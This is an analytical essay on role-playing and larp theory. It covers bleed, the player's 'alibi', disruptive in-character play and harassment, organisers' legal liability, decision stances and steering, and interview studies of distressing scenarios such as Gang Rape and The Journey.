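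Frames might seem beyond dispute, because bleed has to pass between two things. Stenros makes a similar point about games that play with their own borders, which presuppose a difference between play and the rest of life. But the need for two things could be an accident of the word "bleed". Calleja regards play as a part of reality like any other, and someone who agrees could say that experiences in a game change people as any others do. That may be enough to explain the shy player's confidence, but it works less well for the sadness on the bus. Explaining what is unusual about that sadness requires distinguishing the game, in which the boy died, from life outside it, where he never existed.

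## When does "it was my character, not me" hold as an excuse?

The agreement around a game usually includes an alibi, meaning that players don't judge each other by what their characters do. *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing* (Montola, 2010) describes the magic circle as a "social alibi" for things people don't ordinarily do. Hugaas adds that players may make this agreement without noticing.

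The word "alibi" is slightly misleading, because the player was in the room and said the words, whereas a suspect with an alibi was somewhere else. The player claims only that her words don't show what she is like.

### How an alibi works

Suppose an accountant playing an inquisitor in a weekend larp tells a weeping prisoner that her sister will burn in the morning. If he said something like this at work, his colleagues would conclude that he was cruel. At the larp, people attribute it to his role, since the organisers cast him as an inquisitor and inquisitors talk like that. The woman playing the prisoner accepts this explanation, and on Sunday evening she thanks him for the scene and asks him for a lift to the station.

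In *Alibis for Adult Play*, Deterding (2018) defines an alibi as an explanation for someone's behaviour that keeps other people from drawing bad conclusions about who that person is. The explanation can be false or unspoken, as long as other people find it plausible. An adult who builds a model railway with a child is spending time with the child, so nobody can conclude that the adult wants to play with trains, even if that is also true.

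Deterding's theoretical article applies Goffman's ideas about embarrassment to everyday examples and other people's studies. He argues that Western societies expect adults to be responsible and productive, and that playing suggests they are neither, so adults look for respectable reasons to play. They say that wargames train the mind, or that the games console is really a DVD player. He cites a study of a French video-game workshop for older women, who insisted among themselves that they played for pleasure but had a careful justification ready for outsiders.

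These are excuses for playing at all. Once everyone accepts that a game is under way, the game also gives players an excuse for what they do in it. In Twister, players must put their hands and feet on coloured spots, so strangers who would not otherwise touch end up tangled together, and each can say that the rules required it. Role-players usually mean this kind of excuse when they talk about alibi.

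The excuse doesn't work on someone who doesn't know about the game. A dog-walker who hears the inquisitor through a hedge may well call the police. Deterding mentions that organisers of street games put up police tape and festival signs so passers-by can make sense of what they see. Some subjects are also too serious for the excuse to cover, and many people think any game about the Holocaust trivialises it.

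An alibi seems to be weaker the more of the act the player made up. Twister leaves players little choice about what they do. Deterding observes that improvisers have no script to blame, so an audience can take whatever they do as an expression of their personality and desires. Role-players are somewhere in between. The organisers may have written that the inquisitor burns heretics, but the accountant playing the inquisitor came up with the sister.

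Some designers weaken the alibi on purpose. Montola interviewed ten people who had played Wrigstad's *Gang Rape* (2008), a scenario written to be repulsive and to comment on how hard it is to get rape convictions in Sweden. The assault happens only in words. The players of the rapists must describe it while looking the victim's player in the eye, without pausing or repeating themselves. The characters have almost no personality, to discourage players from "hiding" behind them. One man told Montola he was disgusted by what he had come up with. He had an alibi, since everyone had read the whole booklet and chosen to play, but the words were still his own. Montola describes such players as "holding on to the alibi while forfeiting some of the protection".

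### Reputation, inhibition and responsibility

Players use the word "alibi" for several benefits that don't always occur together. An alibi might protect a player's reputation, make her less inhibited, or free her from responsibility for the effects of what she does.

A group can do a lot to protect a player's reputation among its members, because that reputation consists of what they think and say. They can agree not to call a player cruel for what his character does. But they can't promise never to wonder about him, particularly if he asks to play a torturer five times in a row, and their agreement doesn't bind people outside the group.

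Deterding's definition mentions only negative inferences, and players do tend to keep the flattering ones. The shy woman who commanded an army might say that the commander was a bully but that she herself can lead. This is mostly reasonable, because playing a part is good evidence of what a person can do but poor evidence of what she wants. Someone who sings well in a musical can sing, but someone who commits a murder in one hasn't shown any wish to kill. Less comfortably, a player who improvises vicious insults has also shown that he can think of them. Wrigstad's scenario depends on this, and Montola describes the scenario as a demonstration that everyone is capable of fantasising about such things.

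A game can lower a player's inhibitions, but it won't always do so. Hugaas suggests that an alibi may lower a player's "identity defence", an unconscious protection against the stress of having her sense of self questioned, and so free her to explore parts of it. The shy woman could shout because, if it went badly, the commander would be the one who looked foolish. At least two of Bowman's interviewees said that characters let them express sides of themselves that they otherwise never could. But a player may be embarrassed however kind everyone is, and it is hard to tell how much of a player's boldness comes from the alibi. Deterding saw uninhibited behaviour among audience members at immersive theatre shows by the company Punchdrunk, but they were wearing masks and may have felt that nobody could recognise them, whereas larpers often can recognise each other.

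An alibi also doesn't stop a player from judging herself, even if everyone else has excused her. Montola mentions players who feel guilty about what a remorseless character did.

No game can remove a player's responsibility for their effect on other people. If the woman playing the prisoner panics, her panic is real, and the accountant, not the character, caused it.

If she signed up for frightening scenes, the accountant probably hasn't wronged her by frightening her. Her agreement is what excuses him, not the inquisitor's personality. That agreement covers only what she agreed to, and she can withdraw it, which many larps have agreed signals for. An alibi is a reason not to think of him as a cruel man, but it doesn't settle whether he should have stopped when she went white.

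Some larpers have made the same complaint about their own community. Bowman cites Bjarke Pedersen, who calls "what happens in larp stays in larp" a lie, and R. Høgdall, who writes that the alibi lets players do "horrid stuff because 'it's just a game'".

### My guy syndrome

Role-players call the habit of defending disruptive play as what the character would do "my guy syndrome" ("my guy would never let that go"). The phrase's origin is unclear. Bowman described the problem, without using the name, based on interviews from 2011 and early 2012. She writes that when a player says "it's what my character would do", others may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that the player had a motive of his own.

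In Ben and Anna's game, the group has spent four sessions collecting 900 gold coins to ransom the brother of Anna's knight. One night Ben's thief takes the money and rides off. Anna is furious, and Ben says that his character is a thief and thieves steal.

This may be true, and it is a good answer to anyone who concludes that Ben would rob his flatmate. But Anna is annoyed that he has wasted four evenings of other people's play. The thief can't be responsible for that, because the thief doesn't know that there are any players.

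Ben also made up the thief's personality, though he talks as if he had discovered it. He could have created a thief who is loyal to his friends, or let this one become loyal after three months on the road with them. Even without those changes, the thief could have done several things that night. He could have counted the money and put it back, taken ten coins, or robbed the merchant in the next room. He could have stolen everything and left a trail the knight could follow, which would have given everyone something to do the next evening. A personality usually rules out some actions but leaves several open. Ben chose among those, and Anna can reasonably ask him why he chose as he did.

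The excuse is also unfair to the other players. Any sensible band of travellers would have left a known thief behind weeks ago, and a knight who has just lost her brother's ransom might well hang him. The others put up with the thief because Ben is their friend and needs someone to play, so Ben is relying on them not to do what their characters would do.

Ben's best reply is that many groups want consistent portrayal. Bowman borrows the terms "immersionists" for players who care most about immersion and "simulationists" for those who want a realistic fictional world. Both might find it ridiculous if a thief turned honest whenever the party's own purse was within reach. Other groups enjoy betrayal. Some of Bowman's interviewees described *Vampire: The Masquerade*, in which characters scheme against each other for power, as full of secrets and backstabbing, and many still liked playing such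 games. Too much suspicion also does damage. One interviewee, Ben Mandall, argued with a fellow player who refused to accept that Mandall's feelings were separate from his character's. Nobody can safely play an unpleasant character if players treat everything a character does as a message from its player.

The reply works if the group does want this. If Anna agreed to a campaign in which the characters may betray each other, she has little to complain about. But the robbery is excusable because the other players wanted a game like that, not because it fits the thief's personality. The same robbery by the same thief would be rude in a group that didn't want it.

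Bowman also reports the game designer John Wick's view that immersion is selfish if it doesn't enhance the story or contribute to other people's enjoyment. This seems too strong, since a quiet player absorbed in her character takes nothing away from anyone. Ben's absorption isn't the problem either, because the money would be gone even if he hadn't been absorbed at all.

Often nobody has said what kind of game it is. Six of Bowman's interviewees blamed organisers for not explaining this in advance, four admitted that players often don't want to discuss their preferences, and three said that people wrongly assume everyone else wants what they want. Ben may have believed he was livening things up.

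### What thirty players said about conflict

Bowman heard about more than quarrels like Ben and Anna's. Between February 2011 and January 2012 she interviewed 21 men and 9 women, 20 of them in the United States and 10 in Europe. Eighteen had run games as well as played in them. Some answered questions by email, and others talked to her over Skype or at home. She asked about groups that had split up, bleed, games that provoke conflict, and ways to resolve it. She sorted the answers into themes before consulting most of the research literature, so that she would not take her themes from existing theories.

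| Source of conflict | An example from the interviews | People who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Splits within groups | A game ended completely because of a conflict | 8 |
| Online communication | People were readier to be aggressive in writing | 8 |
| Intimate relationships | A break-up harmed the whole group | 6 |
| Different ideas of good play | Disputes about the rules divided the community | 4 |
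| Game masters' power | The game master had favourites | 6 |
| Bleed | A player avoided, distrusted or attacked a character because of who was playing it | 8 |

Much of this could happen in a choir or a football club, as Bowman says of the splits and the relationships. Role-playing is more unusual in letting people carry on a quarrel through their characters. Stef Howsare, who ran an online *Vampire* game, received death threats after her character seized power and became the vampires' Prince. She knew the threats weren't serious, but they still shocked her, and she considered giving up the role.

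Bowman doesn't list in-character excuses among the topics for her questionnaire, so players may have brought them up unprompted. But she gives no count of them, and the study can't show how often players use the excuse or how often it is honest.

### Grudges and harassment in character

The deniability that lets the accountant play an inquisitor also helps someone who wants to hurt a particular person. Deterding points out that people can flirt or air a grievance in play without anyone losing face, because they can always say they were joking. This is often harmless or even kind. Three of Bowman's interviewees talked about players using a game to flirt with someone they liked, and three about players working through a real conflict in character. But four described people who targeted a character to upset the player, and in two of these stories the culprit was disappointed when the player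 didn't react. That disappointment undermines the excuse, because the character doesn't know the other player exists and so can't want to upset them.

Bill Maxwell described the worst case, which happened in a *Vampire* game he was running. In revenge, one player used between-session actions to act out an abuse fantasy against an ex-lover, who did not want it. Maxwell threw the player out, and some of the other players, including his own brother, stayed angry about it for fifteen years. This is Maxwell's side of the story, but it shows that players can resent a game master for years for rejecting the excuse.

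A player's motives are often unclear, because nobody else can see how immersed he is and he may not know what is driving him. A man who is still angry about a loan may play his character's hatred with unusual energy and believe that all of it is the character's. In *Ritualizing the LARP Experience*, Bowman gives real disputes that affect rivalries between characters as an example of bleed-in, and warns that the alibi isn't always enough to get people smoothly out of a game.

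To judge a player's motive, a group can look at whether his villain torments everyone or only one woman's characters, whether her next character gets the same treatment, and whether he carries on after she has privately asked him to stop. But a game master doesn't need to establish the motive before stepping in. If the woman doesn't want the scenes, that is reason enough to end them, even if the man was sincerely immersed. His motive matters more in deciding what happens next, because a player who got carried away may need only a conversation, while one who was acting on a grudge probably shouldn't be in the game.

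Twenty-one of Bowman's interviewees said that players in conflict should talk out of character, sixteen suggested asking the organisers for support or mediation, and ten said that organisers should remove a player who is at fault, temporarily or permanently. Talking is sensible advice for Anna and Ben, but it is worse advice for someone whose ex-partner is harassing her, because it sends her into another conversation with him.

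Groups are often slow to exclude anyone, and Bowman thinks this is especially true in America, where communities let bad behaviour continue for the sake of inclusiveness. She connects this with a popular essay about "geek" social circles, which suggests that people who have felt rejected come to see any exclusion as evil. Some organisations have formal procedures. The Mind's Eye Society (formerly the Camarilla), for example, has a written code of conduct and coordinators whom players can email. Two interviewees praised the system but stressed that the coordinators have to be active and available.

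### Liability at larps

The players' agreement does not bind a court. Russell Murdock, an American environmental lawyer who reviewed the legal risks of larp in Torner's *Special Issue* of the *International Journal of Role-Playing* (2018), concludes that having played a character "offers little defense in most legal contexts". His example is *McDonald v. State*, a 2005 Texas case in which a man had sexually abused a child, partly during role-playing games about vampires and werewolves. The child played an adult woman in the games, but his touching her in character still counted as sexual abuse because she was a child.

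Most of Murdock's article is about organisers. Courts have decided few cases about larps, so he reasons from cases, nearly all American, about parties, employers and landowners, and he warns that local laws differ. According to Murdock, an organiser is usually not liable for participants' crimes. The exceptions are when the organiser has a special relationship with the offender or could reasonably have foreseen the harm. So an organiser who ignored several complaints about a player would presumably struggle to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable.

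Organisers are more often liable for what their staff do. An employer can be liable for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, sometimes even when the act is a crime, and the same can apply to volunteers whom the organiser directs. Liability for sexual assault is narrower. Murdock cites a ruling that the employer is liable only if the assault arose from the work, not if the job merely brought the two people together. He still thinks a court might find a special relationship between an organiser and a volunteer. He tells organisers to vet staff and volunteers and to give no position to anyone suspected of past sexual predation.

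Some of the risks have nothing to do with characters. Organisers must take reasonable care to make the site safe or warn people about its dangers, and those who sell alcohol may have to pay damages if a drunken guest kills someone on the drive home.

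## From what position does a player decide what a character does?

When Ben defended the theft of the ransom by saying that thieves steal, he implied that he had only asked himself what his thief would do. Players sometimes decide this way, but at other times they ask what would make a good evening or keep the character alive, and then look for a reason the character might have. Role-players call these positions stances and have argued about them since the 1990s.

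### From Usenet to The Forge

Much of the early argument took place in rec.games.frp.advocacy, a group on Usenet, a network of text forums older than the web. In *FAQ*, a glossary for the group, Krishnaswami (1996) credited Kevin Hardwick and Sarah Kahn with four stances. A player in the in-character stance tries to feel what the character feels. In the actor stance, she tries to portray the character convincingly for the others, for instance by finding the right voice. In the author stance, she shapes the character from outside, perhaps making him a member of a hated tribe so that the game will be more interesting. In the audience stance, she watches the game and judges whether it gives her what she wants.

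John Kim, another member, thought these terms imposed a cinematic view of play. Some players care little about plot and would rather explore the setting or figure out how its gadgets work, so he proposed more stances, such as the tourist, the scholar and the engineer. Kahn answered that his list described what people enjoy, while hers described the position from which they view the game. A tourist, for example, may enjoy a strange city through a character who has never seen it, or as herself while her character, who grew up there, takes it for granted.

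The American designer Ron Edwards, in *GNS and Other Matters of Role-Playing Theory* (2001), reworked the list for The Forge, a web forum about independent role-playing games. He defined stance as how a person makes decisions for a character, which changed the meaning of some of the terms. In his actor stance, a player considers only what the character knows and wants. This resembles the older in-character stance, except that the player doesn't have to feel anything. Edwards complained that people often confused actor stance with performing. A player who says "she opens the door" in a flat voice can be in actor stance, while one who puts on an accent may not be, because the stance depends only on how the player made the decision.

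### A trapped door

Suppose Ben's thief creeps ahead through a cellar and finds a door with a crossbow behind it, set to fire when the door opens. The game master tells Ben this across the table, so Anna hears it too. Guards drag the thief away before he can warn anyone. Ten minutes later Anna's knight reaches the same door, looking for her brother.

In *actor stance*, Anna uses only what the knight knows and perceives. The knight is in a hurry and thinks her brother is in the next room, so she opens the door and the bolt hits her. In the same stance, the knight would check the door first if she had checked every door since a trap took two of her fingers.

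In *author stance*, Anna chooses the knight's action based on what she herself wants, then gives the knight a motive for it. She wants the knight to live long enough to find her brother, so she decides that the knight will be careful. Then she has the knight wonder why the thief hasn't come back, stand to one side, and push the door open with a spear. Anna could also use author stance to hurt the knight. If she thinks the best scene of the night would be the brother finding his sister bleeding on the floor, she has the knight fling the door open and makes impatience the knight's motive.

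*Pawn stance* is author stance, except that the player doesn't give the character a motive. Anna says "I'm not opening that" and moves the knight to the next corridor like a piece on a board.

In *director stance*, Anna decides something about the world around the knight. She might say that there is a window beside the door, or that a rat set off the crossbow an hour ago. Many groups leave such decisions to the game master.

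Someone who hears only that the knight opened the door can't tell which stance Anna was in, because she could have ignored the trap or aimed for it. Anna may not be sure either. Edwards thought people change stance frequently, often without thinking about it.

### Metagaming

In Krishnaswami's glossary, "metagame" covers anything that concerns the players and the game master rather than the characters, including how long each player is the centre of attention. Metagaming usually means something narrower: using knowledge that the player has and the character lacks. Anna metagames if she has the knight reach for the spear because she knows about the crossbow. She also metagames if she has the knight fling the door open to get shot, although people are less likely to complain about that. But author stance doesn't always involve this kind of metagaming. Anna might send the knight in first only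 because she has hardly spoken all evening.

Groups disagree about whether metagaming is wrong. Edwards describes players agreeing "You hit him high and I'll hit him low" when their characters have had no chance to plan the attack, then inventing an explanation afterwards. Some groups would call this cheating and others teamwork. He also describes opposite complaints about secrets. One group tells off a player because her character reveals a secret whose importance only the player understands. In another group, a player is angry with someone whose character keeps quiet about something that would have transformed the scene.

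Edwards connects these differences with three aims of play, the "GNS" of his title. Gamists compete, and usually want the freedom of pawn stance when something is at stake. Narrativists want to produce a story with a theme, so they tend to use actor stance only at particular moments. Simulationists want to explore a consistent fictional world, and usually treat actor stance as the default and agree on when players may leave it. Edwards is describing how people have tended to play, and he calls the whole essay "What Ron Thinks". The three aims help explain why Anna's spear might annoy one group but not another.

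Even if the group agrees on actor stance, Anna can't forget what she heard. She has to work out what the knight would have done if Anna had never known about the crossbow. This is easy if the knight always checks doors or never does. If the knight checks about one door in three, there may be no definite answer. The other players will be suspicious if the knight checks this one. If the knight doesn't, Anna may have made that choice just to look honest, in which case knowing about the trap has still influenced her. She could roll a die, or let someone who was in the kitchen when the game master described the trap decide. Some players prefer not to know. Kahn mentions people who leave the room or try to block out events their characters don't witness, though many others stay and watch.

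### Steering

A player at a table can stop to think before announcing what her character does. A larp player has everyone in the room looking at her, so she has to adjust her character while she plays. Markus Montola, Jaakko Stenros and Eleanor Saitta named this "steering" in their 2015 essay *The Art of Steering*. Steering means guiding a character's behaviour for the player's reasons, not the character's.

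This is close to Edwards's author stance, and the two traditions knew of each other. *Indie Gaming Meets the Nordic Scene* examines recordings of a panel that Edwards shared with Tobias Wrigstad, the jeepform designer, at an Italian convention in 2010. But stance describes how a player makes a particular decision, while steering can also be a series of small nudges over a whole weekend. The accountant who plays an inquisitor might steer for any of these reasons:

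| What the accountant wants | What the inquisitor does | A reason the inquisitor could have |
|---|---|---|
| A better scene | Delays the interrogation until the hall is full | He wants the prisoner's disgrace to be public |
| To include a newcomer who is standing alone | Orders the newcomer's character to write down the confession | The law requires a record |
| To keep people off some icy steps | Has the guards bring the prisoner in at the back | He fears a rescue attempt at the front |
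| A rest | Shuts himself in the chapel for an hour | He prays before passing sentence |
| To seek bleed | Asks the prisoner how she lost her faith, as the accountant lost his | He suspects heresy |
| To avoid bleed, because the accountant's own sister is ill | Threatens the prisoner's land and leaves her sister out of it | He wants the land for the church |

The right-hand column keeps each act plausible. *Steering for Better Roleplay*, a guide by the larp group Dystopia Rising Texas for its players, calls this coherence. According to the guide, most players try to at least appear coherent while also staying true to what the character would do. An act can appear coherent without being true to the character. The other players see a pious man going to pray and can carry on undisturbed. Only the accountant has to put up with the discrepancy if he knows that the inquisitor would have finished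 with the prisoner first.

The player can make steering easier by preparing for it. If his inquisitor has already gone to pray twice on Friday, nobody will wonder why he does it again on Saturday. But sometimes there is no good reason within the fiction for what the player needs to do, or no time to find one. If the woman playing the prisoner slips on the steps, he should just grab her.

### Telling steering from bleed-in

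In both steering and bleed-in, something from the player's life affects what the character does. The usual distinction is that steering is deliberate and bleed-in mostly isn't. The innkeeper's sullenness was bleed-in because her player didn't choose it. If the player had thought "I'm too tired to be cheerful tonight" and decided to make the innkeeper sullen, that would have been steering.

The two can also occur in sequence. The player may notice halfway through the evening that the innkeeper is sullen, see that the other players enjoy this, and keep it up on purpose. Or, as Bowman notes, the player may steer towards bleed, but can choose only the situation. The accountant can have his inquisitor ask about lost faith, but may then feel nothing, or something he didn't expect.

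A choice is harder to classify when the player is wrong about her reasons. Suppose Anna has the knight spare a captured bandit and believes she is doing it for the story. In fact, she likes the man who plays the bandit and would have let anyone else's character hang. She made the choice deliberately, so it looks like steering, but her affection influenced it without her noticing, as in bleed-in. It seems best to call it both.

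Habit is another difficulty. An experienced larper may draw newcomers into scenes without consciously deciding to, even though this serves one of her purposes as a player. Either such habits count as steering, and steering isn't always deliberate, or they don't, and a player who gets very good at steering will gradually stop doing it, which would be odd.

*Becoming Breadthrog* (Wilcox and Marshall, 2024) gives an example from outside a game. Wilcox and Marshall asked people on social media what they would do as Breadthrog, a hot-tempered barbarian poet who creeps into a dragon's lair and finds a young woman by a fire. One person chose a duel of insults in verse, since Breadthrog is a poet. Another politely asked the woman to stop pillaging, apologised for the accusation, concluded that the landed aristocracy had tricked him, and joined her in a revolution. The answer ended, "But, you know,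 that's just me." Wilcox and Marshall think this person ignored the clues about Breadthrog and brought their own outlook to the situation. That could be bleed-in, or the person may have been joking from the start. We can tell from the closing remark only that, by the end of the answer, they had noticed they were responding as themselves.

Asking a player why her character did something often helps, especially soon afterwards, but her answer isn't conclusive. Players who use author stance are practised at inventing plausible motives for their characters after the fact, and they may do the same for themselves. The distinction is still useful to the player, even if nobody else can apply it reliably. Dystopia Rising Texas suggests steering as a way to notice bleed. A player who regularly asks herself why she is sending her character across the room will sometimes find that neither she nor the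 character has a reason, and she can then look for what else prompted the move.

### Does steering damage immersion?

Many larpers want to think and feel as their characters for as long as possible, and some designers have written manifestos in favour of playing this way. Steering has an obvious drawback for these players. In *diegetic steering* (2016), a larper writes that steering takes extra effort and "creates an immersion gap". This is plausible, because while the accountant is thinking about the newcomer by the wall, he isn't thinking as the inquisitor.

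But the same larper had a reason to want steering. About a year earlier, their best performance so far had left them isolated from the rest of the larp, and they found articles about steering while looking for a remedy. In the post, they warn that immersed players may put the character's desires before the needs of the larp. They prefer "diegetic" steering, which is done from within the fiction. For example, a hermit who has shut himself away might receive a letter from his dying father. The letter could spare the player an interruption, but somebody has to think of it, and a player who arranges it before the game is still steering.

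Other larpers regard steering as unavoidable, something players do all the time whether or not they acknowledge it. A post titled *2015 Knudepunkt Book* summarises the steering essay with everyday examples, such as leaving a scene to go to the bathroom or joining one out of boredom. Kahn made a similar point about tabletop games in 1996. Characters presumably need the bathroom too, but players hardly ever act out those visits, and leaving them out is an author's decision. The larp blog post *self steering* goes further, treating the character as a tool for an activity and advising the player to direct it towards whatever works for her.

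The two sides don't really contradict each other. If every player steers, a ban on steering would be hopeless, but steering may still do harm. How much harm it does probably depends on when a player steers and how practised she is. These arguments rest on players' accounts of their own experience.

Steering can also serve immersion. Mike Pohjola, a Finnish designer who had championed immersion since 1999, wrote about this in *Steering for Immersion in Five Nordic Larps*, an essay in the same 2015 collection. For example, a player who can't feel like a monk while two people beside him discuss train times might have the monk go and sit in the dark chapel. He loses a minute of immersion by stopping to make that decision, but may then stay immersed for an hour.

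Immersion probably can't be continuous, which weakens the objection to steering. Edwards describes immersion as the sense of being "possessed" by the character. He thinks this feeling goes with actor stance, which is incompatible with author or director stance, though he doesn't know whether the feeling leads to the stance or the reverse. If he is also right that players change stance frequently, most immersion must come in stretches. Even the larper who worried about the gap calls full immersion an "unreachable desire".

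### Taking part and watching

Larp theorists call a player a "first-person audience", and Kahn's audience stance covers this kind of watching. Her example is a player who finds a scene funny when her character doesn't. Edwards wasn't convinced that an audience stance exists, but he and Kahn may not disagree about what players do. He had defined stance as a way of making decisions, and a player can laugh at a scene without making one.

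Bowman describes the player as inhabiting the headspace of both "self" and "other". She compares this with drama therapy, where "distancing" refers to the amount of space between a client and a role. Therapists value that space because it lets clients feel strong emotions and still reflect on them. The comparison explains why it is useful to be aware of both self and other, but not how people do it.

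Players may alternate between stances. Kahn pictured the stances as platforms above the game, with players hopping from one to another. Wilcox and Marshall propose that fiction writers similarly move between three levels, from full immersion in a character to critical distance. They also describe a reader who shares the character Breadthrog's joy at seeing his wife again, then remembers that the climax of the novel is near and expects something to happen to her.

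At the trapped door, Anna seems to decide as the knight and react as an audience member at the same time. She says the knight's cheerful line about being home by supper, and her own stomach tightens as she says it. She can do this without two complete minds by keeping track of what the knight knows while knowing more herself, as people do when they walk a friend towards a surprise party. In actor stance she leaves the crossbow out of the knight's decision, but it can still frighten her as a member of the audience. If she had left the room while the game master described the trap, the decision would have been easier, but the moment before it would have been much less exciting for her.

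## Why do some designers try to produce bleed?

Anna was afraid at the trapped door only because she happened to overhear the game master, but designers of horror games want to frighten players on purpose. The jeepform collective saw bleed as a way to do this. In a dictionary entry that Montola quotes, they explain that it is often easier to frighten the player first and let the fear pass to the character. Anna may feel nothing when the game master tells her that her knight is terrified, but if she is terrified herself, the knight's voice will shake without any acting.

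Other designers hope that players will learn something by feeling what a character feels, and some simply think that a larp, like a film, should be able to upset people.

### The Turku manifesto

Immersionists see immersion as the whole point of role-playing. Mike Pohjola put this view most bluntly in his *Manifesto of the Turku School*, published around 2000. Gade, Thorup and Sander reprinted it with their own comments in *As Larp Grows Up* (2003).

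Pohjola approves of immersion, which he calls by the Finnish word *eläytyminen*, and of simulating a society. He rejects playing to win and playing to tell a story. He argues that real people don't try to win at life. He also says a game master can't tell a planned story through players, because players who are free to act will change it, and players who aren't have become an audience.

The manifesto includes a vow of ten promises. A player who takes it promises to build her character from the subconscious outwards, avoid stage acting, and follow the game master's wishes even if she enjoys the game less. She also promises not to let anything outside the game affect how she plays, except safety or something equally critical. Pohjola's examples of what to exclude are entertaining others, advancing the plot and guiding beginners. She must keep to this even if she spends "the entire game alone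 in a closet". The vow rules out most steering, so the accountant who had his inquisitor find a job for a lonely newcomer would have broken it.

Pohjola asks for all this because he thinks people don't know themselves well. They form a picture of themselves early, in one society, and never see how it could be different. Living as someone else for a while gives them something to compare it with. He also planned to invent a utopia, try it out in larps and fix whatever went wrong.

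The term "bleed" did not exist yet, but Pohjola was hoping for bleed-out. He wanted bleed-in much less, because the player is supposed to mould herself to the game master's vision. Probably no one can have one without the other, because a player who builds a character's subconscious has to draw on what she knows about subconscious fears, and most of that comes from her own.

Pohjola wrote provocatively to start arguments and, as he admits, took one chapter's style from the *Communist Manifesto*. He did start arguments, but he also gave Turku a bad name. Morten Gade, commenting on the text, reports that "Turku" was almost a curse in Denmark. By 2003 Pohjola thought the division between the styles was becoming less important.

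### From the closet to the group

Henri Hakkarainen and Jaakko Stenros wanted a neutral definition of role-playing games. Their Meilahti model defines a role-playing game as what players create by interacting with each other or with a game master within a fictional frame, which covers both *Dungeons & Dragons* and Pohjola's larps. A player's inner experience becomes relevant to the others' game once she expresses it. Hakkarainen and Stenros call what someone does alone daydreaming. They don't consider it inferior, but by their definition the player in the closet is barely role-playing.

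In another essay that Gade and colleagues published, Joc Koljonen describes a similar disagreement with a Swedish friend. Koljonen thinks larp happens in each player's mind, so a player whose character would want to be alone improves the game by being alone. Her friend thinks it happens in the scenes that players create together, so that player is withholding something from everyone else. A designer who agrees with Koljonen will try to help each player become absorbed, while one who agrees with her friend will pay more attention to what players do to each other. Most techniques for producing bleed depend on these interactions.

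The Norwegian designers Eirik Fatland and Lars Wingård had already moved in this direction in *Dogma 99*, a manifesto for people who write larps. They defined larp as a meeting between people who relate to each other through their roles. Signatories promised not to write a main plot or merely supporting characters, and not to intervene once play had begun. Fatland and Wingård also banned secrets, so any player who asked could read all the documents beforehand. They suspected organisers often kept secrets out of habit, or to make the people who knew them feel important.

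Not everyone followed them. Lassila's 2003 larp about heroes disguised as villains would have been pointless if the players had read each other's roles. But openness became common in games that aimed at strong emotion. Everyone reads the whole booklet before playing Wrigstad's *Gang Rape*, and players of *Just a Little Lovin'*, a larp from 2011, use the breaks between acts to negotiate what has happened to their characters. A player who knows what is coming can prepare for it and help the others make it more distressing, so she may not feel less than a player who is surprised.

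### How a design makes bleed more likely

The most direct method is to cast players as characters whose lives resemble their own. In Østergaard's *Fat Man Down* (2009), the organisers cast the fattest male player as a man whose weight is ruining his life. The others improvise remarks about the character's body that apply equally to the player's, so he doesn't have to imagine how it feels to hear them. According to Montola, the scenario is supposed to be much harder on the tormentors. One person declined to talk to Montola about it because of a bad experience.

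Designers can also weaken the alibi, as Wrigstad does with his nearly empty characters. Montola explains the effect as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they do something that doesn't fit their view of themselves. A player given only a name can't attribute his cruelty to the character's history, as he could with nine pages about a cruel man's childhood, so he has to find another way to live with what he said. The rule that players must look each other in the eye strengthens the effect. One man said his own emotions grew stronger when he noticed how the other player, rather than her character, was reacting.

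Long, unbroken play and physical surroundings are supposed to produce bleed by removing reminders that this is a game. In *Ground Zero*, a larp about the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war, players sat in a bomb shelter and listened to news of the destruction of the American East Coast until the power failed. Then a bomb hit the city above them with a roar, and they stayed in the dark for hours. The darkness was real, and players had to sit through those hours instead of hearing a game master say "hours pass", as they might at a table.

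Koljonen sees a limit to this realism. She writes that when players really fight or put themselves under serious psychological strain, the effects carry over into ordinary life, so organisers add safety systems, which remind players that they are in a game. She also suspects that people who get used to authentic medieval shoes forget how to imagine them.

Some designers have players speak a character's hidden thoughts aloud in an inner monologue. This probably works because a player who might have played the scene with only vague sadness has to put it into first-person words, and because the other players learn something their characters don't know, which may change how they feel about the scene.

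Workshops before play let players practise such techniques and get to know each other. If two people spend a day building a friendship between their characters, some of the friendship is likely to be real, so it hurts more when one of the characters dies. The designer arranges relationship bleed-in to make emotional bleed-out more likely.

### Montola's interviews about two distressing scenarios

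Research on *Ground Zero* had already shown that players could find a game claustrophobic and distressing and still think it was very good. But those players had written their accounts for the organisers, under their own names. Montola wanted to know whether short scenarios played in a bare room could have the same effect. He chose *Gang Rape* because it had a reputation for producing strong effects with simple rules, and Axelzon's *The Journey* (2010) because people considered it much easier to take part in.

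*Gang Rape* lasts about two hours. Its three scenes cover the events before the assault, the assault and a short aftermath. The players must choose a time and place they can relate to personally. During the assault, the attackers' players decide everything that physically happens, but the victim's player decides what the attackers feel, so the attackers' players can't choose to have their characters feel nothing.

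*The Journey* is a three-hour game for four players and a game master, inspired by Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. A man, a mother, her daughter and a stranger are crossing a ruined country. The stranger makes the mother become his lover in return for protection. The others abandon the daughter when she falls ill, go back for her, and eat her after the stranger kills her. Later the mother leaves the injured man behind. Each player receives instructions for each of the 26 scenes and can improvise only how and why things happen. The players are as helpless as their characters, and one said they had never wanted so strongly to change things.

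Montola interviewed five players of *The Journey* in addition to the ten players of *Gang Rape*. The fifteen were aged 19 to 42, and many had role-played for ten to twenty years. He talked to most of them within a week of play, but four had played *Gang Rape* more than a year before. For *The Journey*, he sought out people who had played the man or the mother because he expected those parts to be the hardest.

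Most players reported physical reactions, including crying, shaking, sweating and feeling cold, and one nearly vomited when picturing a body. A man who had played an attacker said the assault took perhaps twenty minutes but felt like hours. Some players of both attackers and victims reported sexual arousal, which one of them found "quite out of place". The man who was disgusted by his own inventions also felt inadequate because he couldn't come up with more of them, which sounds more like stage fright than bleed. Montola distinguishes *direct bleed*, where the player feels what the character feels, from *indirect bleed*, such as a player's guilt about a character who feels none.

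Afterwards, most players felt unusually close to at least some of the people they had played with, including those whose characters had hurt theirs. A few had bad feelings towards another player for days. Long after the game, one man was still afraid of the person who had played the stranger.

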